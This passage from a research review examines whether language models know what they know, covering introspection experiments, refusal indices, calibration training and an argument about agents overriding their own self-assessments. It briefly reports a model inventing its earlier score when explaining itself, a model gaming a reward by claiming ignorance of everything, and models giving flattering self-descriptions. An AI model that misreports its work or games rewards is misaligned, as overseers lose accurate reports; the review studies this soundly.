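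This makes it unlikely that the result is a side effect of where the probe was, but the evidence doesn't fully support the label "first-person". The experiment compared two things that confidence might track, but didn't compare the model with an outside predictor. Questions that leave one small model undecided may well leave others undecided, so a different model could perhaps learn to predict the first model's consistency from the questions alone. The training also left each network unable to answer questions, which means a modified copy was predicting the original. Training each of the ten models to predict the others would show how much of the signal is available only to the model itself.

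However the models obtain the signal, it can't reveal a wrong answer that they give consistently. Yax and colleagues think a model may be unable to detect such errors itself, because it has access to its beliefs but not to the truth.

They suggest that people may be in a similar position, citing a 2021 study by Caziot and Mamassian which found that people's confidence in what they perceive reflects self-consistency more closely than accuracy. The two studies define consistency differently. Caziot and Mamassian used the probability that a person would give the same answer again. If a model's answers split evenly four ways, for example, its output consistency is 0, but its consistency by Caziot and Mamassian's definition is 25%.

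### Passing a question to a teammate

Ackerman chose opt-out tests partly because a model's statements about itself may only imitate what people write about themselves. In his Delegate Game, a model first takes a baseline test, which shows which questions it can answer. It then sees 50 other questions and which of them a simulated teammate got right. For each new question, the model can answer or leave it to the teammate, and its goal is to maximize the team's score.

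Ackerman tested 17 models released between early 2024 and August 2025 on hard science problems and obscure factual questions, each in a multiple-choice and a short-answer version. A model that can tell what it knows should answer the questions it got right in the baseline test and delegate the others.

But a model could also do this by delegating whatever looks difficult. Ackerman therefore used partial correlations, which measure how closely a model's choices matched its baseline results after removing the effect of other factors. These included the subject, question length, the share of non-letter characters and, for the science problems, how hard people had rated them. Where a model's token probabilities were available, he also asked it what percentage of college-educated people would get each question right, and controlled for its estimate.

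Many models still showed a significant relationship, but the highest partial correlation was about 0.3. Where token probabilities were available, Ackerman also compared models' choices with how spread out those probabilities had been in the baseline test. This is a fairer measure of whether a model uses whatever signal it has, since the signal doesn't have to be accurate. The best model reached nearly 0.5. Newer models generally did better. In an interim analysis, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, five models showed the effect on all four question sets: Grok 3, GPT-4o, DeepSeek's chat model and two versions of Claude Sonnet.

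Surface features of the question often affected delegation as much as the model's own uncertainty did, even when they were misleading. Several models delegated more of the factual questions with numerical answers, although they had scored above average on them in the baseline test. Nearly 30% of the features that significantly predicted delegation were associated with *higher* accuracy.

A model's willingness to delegate also affected the results, much as the rats' attitudes to risk could have affected how often they declined. OpenAI's models tended to answer too many questions themselves, and Grok 3 delegated too many. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet ever scored higher with its teammate than either would have alone, by 5.4 percentage points on the multiple-choice science problems and 8.6 on the short-answer factual questions.

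Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes made up its score on the earlier questions when Ackerman let it explain its choices. It gave the score as 22% when it delegated, and 64% on two occasions when it chose to answer. This supports his decision to rely on models' behavior instead of their self-reports. When he asked models how confident they were, their replies depended more on how the question looked than their choices in the game did.

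The effect was weaker but generally still present when models only chose between answering and delegating, without also giving an answer. This makes it less likely that the effect arose only because the words of a possible answer competed with the word for delegating.

The controls can remove only the cues that Ackerman measured. A question about patch numbers in a video game looks obscure to any reader, and its topic and length may not fully capture that obscurity. Another limitation is that he estimated difficulty for college-educated people, which may differ from difficulty for language models. Controlling for how other models did on each question would have been a stricter test.

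### Avoiding an answer the model can't see

Ackerman's Second Chance Game tests whether a model can predict its own answer. The model gets a question from the baseline test again, with a prompt stating that its previous answer was wrong and that it should choose a different one. The prompt doesn't include the previous answer, so to follow the instruction, the model has to work out what it would have said.

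Models sometimes change their answers just because a prompt is worded differently. To control for this, a neutral version of the prompt said that the answer had been lost in transmission and asked the model to choose again. If a model changes 20% of its answers in the neutral version and 50% in the game, its score is the 30-point increase divided by the largest possible increase, 80 points, or about 0.38. Most of the more recent models scored above zero, but even the best changed their answers only about half as often as they should have.

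A model could also change its answers more often by choosing at random, by picking options it finds implausible or by becoming more erratic. Choosing at random would give accuracy no better than chance on the questions it had previously got wrong, but the models with raised scores beat chance on those questions. A model picking implausible options would rarely choose the option it ranked second in the baseline test, but in the interim analysis, GPT-4o chose that option 73% of the time when it changed its answer to a factual question. Several other models, including Grok 3, did become more erratic. Only GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini and GPT-4.1 passed every check on both sets of questions.

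Models changed their answers more often when they had been less certain in the baseline test. Ackerman finds this odd, because a model that could predict its own answer should find it easiest to avoid one it was sure to give. One explanation is that telling a model that an answer was wrong makes the most obvious option less attractive, whoever gave the answer. This would most often change the model's answer when its top two options were close, and it would then tend to choose the second. Telling the model that *someone else's* answer was wrong would test this explanation. If the model moved away from its own top option just as often, the game wouldn't be evidence that it had predicted its own answer.

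### Comparing a model with an outside predictor

If a model has privileged access to its own state, it should predict its own behavior better than another model can. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained pairs of models on the same facts about how one of them behaves, then asked both to predict properties of that model's replies to new prompts, such as the second character. Llama 3.1 70B was right about itself 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, generally the more capable model, was right about Llama 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted its own behavior more accurately than Llama predicted GPT-4o's (49.4% to 36.6%), so the advantage didn't depend on which model was more capable.

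In another experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behavior by training it further on replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without any questions about GPT-4o itself. Its predictions about itself then matched its new behavior 35.4% of the time and its old behavior 21.7% of the time. They suggest that the model simulates its answer internally and then works out the property it was asked about. This would explain why models failed to predict features of long replies, such as the name of the main character in a story. Llama also had no advantage over GPT-4o in predicting whether Llama would give in when a user questioned its answer, scoring 74.5% to GPT-4o's 76.5%.

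Simulating an answer doesn't show whether it is right, but Binder and colleagues point out that the model might use the probability of its simulated answer as a measure of confidence. This measure would be close to the consistency signal that Yax and colleagues describe, and would miss the same errors.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, argue that a model may predict itself best only because no other model is as similar to it. For each of 21 open models, they measured which of two nearly identical sentences the model gave a higher probability, then asked it which was better English. If a model had privileged access to its own state, its replies should match its own probabilities better than those of a near-copy, such as the same model trained from a different random start, but they didn't. How well one model's replies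 matched another's probabilities depended on how similar the models were, with no additional advantage when they were the same model.

Comparing near-copies of a model is a better control than comparing models as different as Llama and GPT-4o. But Song and colleagues didn't train their models to predict themselves, which Binder and colleagues had found necessary, so the results don't directly conflict. Repeating Binder and colleagues' experiment with near-copies would help to show whether models read their own state or judge the question.

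An earlier study had treated a model's correct report of its temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are, as introspection. The study that proposed the stricter definition of introspection found that models nearly always reported a high temperature when asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low one when asked for a factual sentence, whatever the actual setting. They were no better at judging their own temperature than other models were at judging it.

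### Predicting which answers will be right

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict, from a question alone, whether Llama would answer it correctly. Llama's predictions were 77.6% accurate and Qwen's were 78.2% accurate. Llama answers about 78% of such questions correctly, so always predicting success would be about as accurate as either model.

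Their other results are more persuasive. When the predictors could also see the answer, Qwen judged both models' answers better than Llama did, probably because it knew more of the right answers. Xiao and colleagues also trained a small Qwen model on the past results of eight models. It distinguished the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's right answers from its wrong ones with a discrimination score of 0.89, compared with 0.86 when trained on that model's results alone. Much of what predicts a model's errors therefore seems to be common to many models.

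Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues point out in *Masked by Consensus* (2026) that this overlap could hide a private signal. Pairs of the models they tested were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions. A probe that can predict whether Llama will answer correctly can therefore do the same fairly well for Qwen, without any information about Qwen.

Researchers trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own internal states or those of another model reading the same question. Over all the questions, a model's own states generally gave no advantage. The researchers then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, where the question's general difficulty can't help predict which model succeeds. On these questions, a model's own states gave better predictions when the subject was factual. The advantage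 was absent in the early layers and increased in later ones, which fits the idea that it comes from retrieving facts. In mathematics there was no advantage even on these questions, perhaps because what makes a problem hard is mostly visible in the problem.

This is the best evidence that models contain private information about what they know, but the amount of information is small. For Gemma-2-9B on trivia questions, averaged over layers, the model's own probe scored 0.034 higher than the outside probe, or 6.8% of the distance between the outside probe and a perfect score. This implies scores of about 0.50 for the outside probe and 0.53 for the model's own, where 0.50 is chance. Part of the advantage may also come from the choice of questions. If the outside probe has learned to rely on signs that its own model will succeed, those signs are misleading on every question where the two models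 differ. The model also may not use the information the probes found.

Tests of how models describe their behavior more generally have mostly found no privileged access. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict how changes to a prompt would affect a model's answer. Each model predicted the effects on the other as well as the other did. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asked models how often they would do things like give in to pressure or misuse a tool. Models gave more flattering answers about themselves than about "capable AI agents in general", but both sets of answers predicted their behavior equally well. The most advanced models showed no clear sign of better self-knowledge.

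### Changing the internal state directly

An experimenter can also avoid visible cues by changing a model's state without changing the question. Lindsey recorded the pattern of activity that a concept, such as text in capital letters, produces in a model, and added it to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation. Lindsey told the model that this might happen and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. With the best choice of layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. They did so before the concept had affected anything they had written, so they could not have inferred it from their own words.

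The prompt gives no clue to the concept, so an outsider who saw only the conversation could not name it. Lindsey's design is therefore better than the Delegate Game at showing whether a model is reading its own state or judging the question. But the design uses artificial states, the models usually failed, and noticing a concept is different from noticing that one doesn't know a birthday.

### Where a model's own decisions change

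Asking for an exact boundary also makes outside knowledge less useful. Harry Mayne's *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* summarizes a 2025 study in which seven language models made predictions from small tables of data. In his example, a model predicts that a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 has a high risk of heart disease. A doctor asks what would have to be different for the model to predict a low risk. If the prediction changes at 110, an answer of 80 would be correct, but the doctor would learn much more about how the model decides from an answer of 110.

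The researchers first recorded each model's prediction for every case in a table, so they knew exactly where its predictions changed. When asked for any change that would reverse a prediction, the models almost always proposed one that worked, but it was often larger than necessary. When asked for the smallest such change, they usually proposed one too small to reverse the prediction. Prompting the models to consider how they would respond to several possible cases made almost no difference.

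General medical knowledge is enough to say that a much lower blood pressure means a lower risk. Finding the exact point at which a particular model changes its prediction requires knowledge of that model, and the models failed at this. Mayne suggests that training does little to reward models for learning about their own decisions. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that log-loss does reward a base model for predicting its own answers, but that doesn't require it to predict how it would answer a different question.

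These boundaries were between two predictions, not between knowledge and ignorance, so a model could do badly on this test and still recognize which birthdays it knows. A similar test could check that directly by giving a model a list of 1,000 people in order of fame and asking it to name the least famous person whose birthday it would get right, without trying any of the dates first. Anyone could guess that the model knows the birthdays near the top of the list, but the model would need information about itself to choose the right person further down.

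## Whether a model's sense of its limits governs what it says

A model that could pick out the birthdays it knows might still invent the others. Whether it represents the boundary of its knowledge would then depend on why it invents them. It might be able to use information about its limits but guess anyway, like a student who bluffs in an oral exam but might admit to not knowing if wrong answers lost marks. Or that information might be in the model but unable to affect its answers, like a bank statement its owner hasn't opened.

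So a model that fails to admit ignorance may still represent the limits of its knowledge. But if that internal signal never affected its behavior, whatever the incentives, it would be useful only to outside observers. Agolli cites evidence on both sides. Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues found in 2026 that models' internal representations of confidence cause them to abstain from answering. Jiawei Wang and colleagues found in the same year that models' stated confidence doesn't guide their abstentions, even when the penalty for errors makes abstaining the best choice. Both findings can be true if a model's stated confidence doesn't come from the signal that drives its behavior.

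### Specific answers about unfamiliar names

The philosopher Paul Grice held that cooperative speakers try to be as informative as the conversation requires, but assert only what they know. When the two aims conflict, they can say something vaguer. Someone who has seen the name Allan Peiper only in a cycling report might call him a cyclist, without guessing where he was born. Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026), in *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, tested whether language models also make vaguer claims when they don't know the specifics.

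The study used the Pythia base models, which have 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Their training text is public, so the researchers could check how often names appeared in it. The models completed sentences such as "Allan Peiper was born in", with either the real name or a similar invented one. In models with more than 2 billion parameters, a probe that read the model's internal state at the end of the name separated real names from invented ones with a discrimination score above 0.90. Another probe, placed just before the completion, could predict whether the model would name something specific or use a general phrase.

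The models nevertheless gave specific completions for both real and invented names. The researchers then compared the probabilities of correct general phrases, such as "his hometown", with those of wrong specific ones. The general phrases were more probable in the smaller models, but the wrong specific ones were more probable in the larger models. Adding background about an invented person shifted the probabilities further toward specific phrases.

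This is weak evidence about assistants, because a base model imitates writers, and few writers would finish that sentence with "his hometown". The larger models may simply be better at predicting what writers would say. But the experiment shows that a signal of unfamiliarity doesn't produce caution by itself.

### Measuring whether refusals track ignorance

Assistants have usually had some training in refusing, but their refusal rate doesn't show whether they refuse the questions they would get wrong, since a model could raise its rate by refusing at random. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a Refusal Index, the rank correlation between how likely a model is to refuse each question and how likely it is to get it wrong. An index of 1 means that the more likely the model is to get a question wrong, the more likely it is to refuse it.

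They estimate the index by giving the questions twice. The model may refuse on the first pass, and on the second it must answer the questions it refused. This shows how many of the refused questions it would have got wrong. The researchers assume that the tendencies to refuse and to fail follow a joint bell curve with correlation ρ, find the ρ that best fits the counts, and convert it to a rank correlation:

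Refusal Index = (6/π) · arcsin(ρ/2)

For example, take a model that refuses 500 of 1,000 questions and would get 500 of the 1,000 wrong if it had to answer them all. Its index depends on how far these two groups overlap:

| Refused questions it would get wrong | Refusal Index |
|---|---|
| 250 of 500 | 0 |
| 270 of 500 | 0.12 |
| 340 of 500 | 0.52 |
| 400 of 500 | 0.80 |
| 500 of 500 | 1 |

The 16 models that Pan and colleagues tested on SimpleQA scored between 0.12 and 0.52. These are some of the results:

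| Model | Questions refused | Right when it answered | Refusal Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 58% | 0.52 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 93% | 37% | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 50% | 32% | 0.42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42% | 32% | 0.30 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6% | 36% | 0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 41% | 14% | 0.12 |

Telling models to be more cautious made them refuse more often but barely changed the index. In five models, the refusal rate varied about four times as much across prompts as the index did. Caution therefore did little to improve the models' choice of which questions to refuse. More accurate models didn't reliably have a higher index either. The best predictor of a model's index was the company family it belonged to, which suggests that training methods matter more than size.

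When models received documents with the questions, the index depended on what the documents contained. Five open models averaged 0.48 on questions they answered from memory, and 0.56 on multiple-choice questions with documents that supported false statements. The average was 0.32 when half the questions came with documents that lacked the answer, and 0.24 when half came with documents that contradicted each other.

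Some of the estimates should be treated with caution. The one for Gemma-3-12B is 0.25, which lies outside its reported confidence interval of −0.07 to 0.19. The index measures how useful a model's refusals are but not whether they come from self-knowledge, because a model could score high by refusing questions that would look hard to anyone.

The gap between what a model registers and what it refuses may also be smaller than these scores suggest. On another set of questions, a probe of Qwen3-32B's internal states separated its right answers from its wrong ones with a score above 0.91. How often the model chose to answer when asked each question repeatedly also scored above 0.91, although a user who asks only once can't see that frequency.

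### What recent frontier models say they know

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, asked three frontier models trivia questions and, in separate conversations, whether they knew the answers. Their reported rates imply the following:

| Model | Right answers | Said "no" when its answer was wrong | Said "no" when its answer was right | Sensitivity (d′) |
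|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 85% | 23% | 5% | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 12% | 3% | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 47% | 16% | 0.95 |

The last column is a measure of discrimination that psychologists use for yes-or-no judgments:

d′ = Φ⁻¹(share of right answers it claimed to know) − Φ⁻¹(share of wrong answers it claimed to know)

Claude Sonnet 4.5 claimed to know 84% of the answers it got right and 53% of those it got wrong. Φ⁻¹ converts these shares to positions on the standard bell curve, 1.01 and 0.06, and the difference between them is its d′, 0.95. GPT 5.2 has almost the same d′ but claims to know the answer more often. Compared with GPT 5.2, Claude said it didn't know the answer for about twice the share of questions it got wrong, but also for about three times the share of those it got right.

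Simple agreement between these replies and the model's accuracy would be a misleading measure. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest agreement of the three models, at 91%, mostly because it was usually right and nearly always answered "yes".

The same problem affects part of *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a broader comparison of 18 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 36 people. The best model slightly exceeded the human averages overall, but most models fell well short in metacognition and self-awareness. The benchmark's knowledge-boundary score is the share of questions on which a model is right and says it knows, or is wrong and says it doesn't. A model that got 90% right and always said it knew would score 90%. The metacognition score also includes a self-assessment questionnaire designed for people, and a model's answers to it may reveal little about what the model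 can monitor.

These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so their abstention and error rates are a poor guide to the strongest models of late 2026.

### Training a model to report what it knows

Park and colleagues also developed a training method called ESMA. It asks a model a question and, in a separate conversation, whether it knows the answer, then rewards the two replies together:

| Answer | Says it knows | Says it doesn't know |
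|---|---|---|
| Right | 2 | 1 |
| Wrong | 0 | 1 |

The reward also has to depend on whether the answer is correct. When the researchers rewarded only the match between a model's claims and its accuracy, the model learned to reply "I don't know" to every question, which made its claims of ignorance correct. Gentler training prevented this, but accuracy still fell from 43% to 36%. When the reward covers both the match and the answer, a model gains nothing by turning a right answer into a wrong one.

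ESMA uses an evolution strategy, which tries many small random changes to a model's weights and moves the weights toward the changes that did best:

θ_new = θ + (α/N) · Σ F̂ᵢ εᵢ

Here θ is the weights, εᵢ is the random change in copy i, F̂ᵢ is how far that copy's reward was above or below average, N is the number of copies, and α sets the step size. This makes it easy to reward behavior across separate conversations.

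Five small models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families had a d′ between 0.04 and 0.64 before training on trivia, and between 0.89 and 1.02 afterwards. Some of this gain came from the models expressing information they already had. The smallest Qwen model started with a d′ of 0.20, which normally corresponds to a discrimination score of about 0.56. But before training, the probabilities it gave to the words "Yes" and "No" already scored 0.67, and training raised this to 0.75.

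The models' improved sensitivity carried over to three other sets of questions and, more weakly, to Chinese, Korean and Spanish. It also carried over to a different way of admitting ignorance. When a prompt let the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model reply "I don't know" instead of answering, its choices matched what it knew 78% of the time, up from 60%, although it had never trained on that prompt.

In the most interesting test, the researchers taught the smallest Qwen model half of a set of facts about fictional events, then applied ESMA using only ordinary trivia. The model's d′ on the fictional questions rose from 0.20 to 0.65. Knowing which questions people generally find hard would not have helped much, though the model may have recognized the questions it had studied.

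However, the models' tendency to say "yes" did not transfer well to the other question sets, where agreement between claims and accuracy fell in four of nine comparisons. The clearest case is the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on NQ Open, a harder set of questions. The reported figures imply that before training it claimed to know the answers to about 8% of the questions it got wrong, and that after training it did so for about 40%. It became better at telling which questions it could answer, but it had learned how often to say "yes" from easier questions.

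Training a model to refuse can make its claims of knowledge a worse guide to whether it is right. Park and colleagues applied an earlier method, R-Tuning, which teaches models to decline questions outside their estimated knowledge. It greatly improved the score it was designed to improve, but d′ fell from 0.44 to −0.24, meaning that the model was more likely to claim knowledge when it was wrong than when it was right.

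### Rewards for calibrated confidence

Another approach asks the model to state a probability with each answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to reason about a question, answer it and state its confidence q. The reward is

R = C − (q − C)²

where C is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% earns 0.49 on average, while stating 100% earns 0.40 and stating 50% earns 0.45. More generally, an honest statement of a chance p earns p² on average, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

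Log-loss would not work as the penalty in this formula. A model with a 50% chance of being right would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average by reporting 50% confidence. It could score 0 by giving an obviously wrong answer and reporting zero confidence in it.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. They compared it with a copy that they rewarded only for right answers, and tested both on six other sets of questions:

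| Measure | Right answers only | Confidence rewarded too |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, training task | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Calibration error, training task | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Discrimination, training task | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Accuracy, other tasks | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration error, other tasks | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Discrimination, other tasks | 0.50 | 0.68 |

Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy among answers with similar confidence. The gain partly carried over to other tasks, where the error was less than half the ordinary model's, but it was still 21 percentage points, compared with 3 on the training task. Discrimination hardly changed. As with ESMA, the model could still rank its answers on new tasks but misjudged how many it would get right. A developer could correct the overall level of confidence using questions with known answers from the new subject, though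 ordinary users rarely have these. The comparison somewhat favors the new method, because the ordinary model was never trained to state its confidence.

Later methods use similar rewards. *RL-ARC* (2026) also penalizes the squared gap between confidence and accuracy, but uses the confidence a model states during its reasoning as well as at the end. *Know More, Know Clearer* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to concentrate its probabilities when its reasoning leads to a right answer and to spread them when it leads to a wrong one. The model was trained on three sets of questions and also tested on eight others, but the main measure was accuracy, which doesn't show whether honest confidence carried over to the other sets. Even when honest confidence does carry over, it may track how consistently a model answers rather than whether the answer is right, as Yax and colleagues found.

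### When an agent rejects its own conclusion

Agolli argues that requiring an AI agent to drop the conclusions it judges unjustified can make it worse at correcting its mistakes.

In Agolli's example, an agent examines a software library and correctly infers that an attacker could exploit one of its functions. A reliable evaluator then warns that investigations like this one are usually defective, though it has found no error in this one. The warning is misleading in this case, but the part of the agent that assesses its reasoning accepts the warning. If the agent keeps its conclusion, it is epistemically akratic, meaning that it believes something while believing that its evidence doesn't justify it.

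The warning is higher-order evidence because it bears directly on the agent's reasoning and only indirectly on the library. Philosophers such as David Christensen and Sophie Horowitz hold that such evidence can defeat a belief even when the evidence is misleading. Suppose a doctor who has been awake for thirty hours works out a dose, and a colleague warns her that doctors that tired usually get such calculations wrong. If she could dismiss the warning on the grounds that her answer is right, she could dismiss every warning about her reliability the same way.

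Other philosophers disagree about how people should respond to misleading warnings. Michael Titelbaum thinks it is a mistake to judge a belief unjustified because of one. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio thinks the belief can remain justified, but she still criticizes people who ignore credible warnings, because the same habit would lead them to ignore accurate ones. She thinks people normally can't ignore only the misleading warnings, because they would have to be sensitive to errors they had failed to notice.

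Agolli replies that an AI agent might be able to. The process that keeps or drops its conclusions could use an internal sign of sound reasoning that its self-assessment can't access. Agolli illustrates this with 1,000 conclusions that have each received a warning:

| Agent's decision | Self-assessment | Sound reasoning | Defective reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps | Approves | 38 | 1 |
| Keeps | Rejects | 57 | 44 |
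| Drops | Approves | 2 | 19 |
| Drops | Rejects | 3 | 836 |

The agent gains a point for each sound conclusion it keeps and loses a point for each defective one. Dropping everything would score 0, and keeping everything would score −800. The agent keeps 95 sound conclusions and 45 defective ones, for a score of 50. If it also had to drop whatever its self-assessment rejected, its score would fall to 37.

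The self-assessment is right in 920 of the 1,000 cases, but that doesn't justify a rule that lets it overrule the agent. Such a rule changes the outcome only in the 101 cases where the agent would otherwise keep a conclusion that the self-assessment rejects, and the self-assessment is wrong in 57 of those.

The self-assessment's objections are still useful. Among the conclusions the agent keeps, 44% of those the self-assessment rejects are defective, compared with 1 in 39 (about 3%) of those it approves. If the agent loses 0.2 points each time it checks a conclusion before reporting it, checking is worthwhile only for the rejected ones. Agolli concludes that the agent should investigate when the self-assessment objects, but should be forced to drop the conclusion only if there is evidence that doing so improves its judgment in such cases.

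This result depends heavily on the scoring. If the penalty for a defective conclusion were more than about 1.3 points, the veto would do better. With a penalty of 3, answering is worthwhile only above 75% confidence, and keeping the 101 disputed conclusions would lose 75 points. Agolli also accepts that a 56% chance of being sound may be too low to justify outright belief. A defender of the defeat view could say the agent should suspend judgment and investigate. That is close to Agolli's advice about what to report, but Agolli and the defender would still disagree about whether the agent may rely on the conclusion in the meantime.

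No one has yet shown that a real system works like Agolli's agent. The closest evidence comes from Kumaran and colleagues, who also found that the probability Gemma 3 12B assigns to its answer predicts whether it will abandon that answer when it receives contrary advice. But this research measures whether answers are right, and a model can reach a right answer through bad reasoning.

### Why agreement is a poor target

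Developers could instead train an agent so that its conclusions and self-assessments agree. But the agent could reach that agreement by dropping sound conclusions or by approving every conclusion it keeps.

Agolli compares two agents that each keep 140 of 1,000 conclusions, although their self-assessments reject all 1,000. For each agent, only 100 of the conclusions are sound. One agent keeps 95 of these and the other keeps 45, so they score 50 and −50 when unsound conclusions kept are subtracted from sound ones kept. Making both agents reject everything their self-assessments reject would bring both scores to 0, which harms the first agent and helps the second. The conflict looks the same in both agents, so repairing it requires independent evidence about which conclusions are sound.

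Park and colleagues found a related danger. They trained their model to make its claims match its actual accuracy, which is a better target than agreement with itself, but the model still learned to meet that target by giving up on the questions. Their joint reward worked better because it also gave credit for correct answers.

A model that doubts an answer can also look it up, state its doubt or make a more general claim, as Grice's cooperative speaker would. If DeepSeek-V3 knew of Kalai's work, it could have said so and admitted that it didn't know his birthday. Agolli's argument doesn't justify the three dates DeepSeek-V3 gave, because nothing suggests that the model had a hidden sign in favor of any of them.
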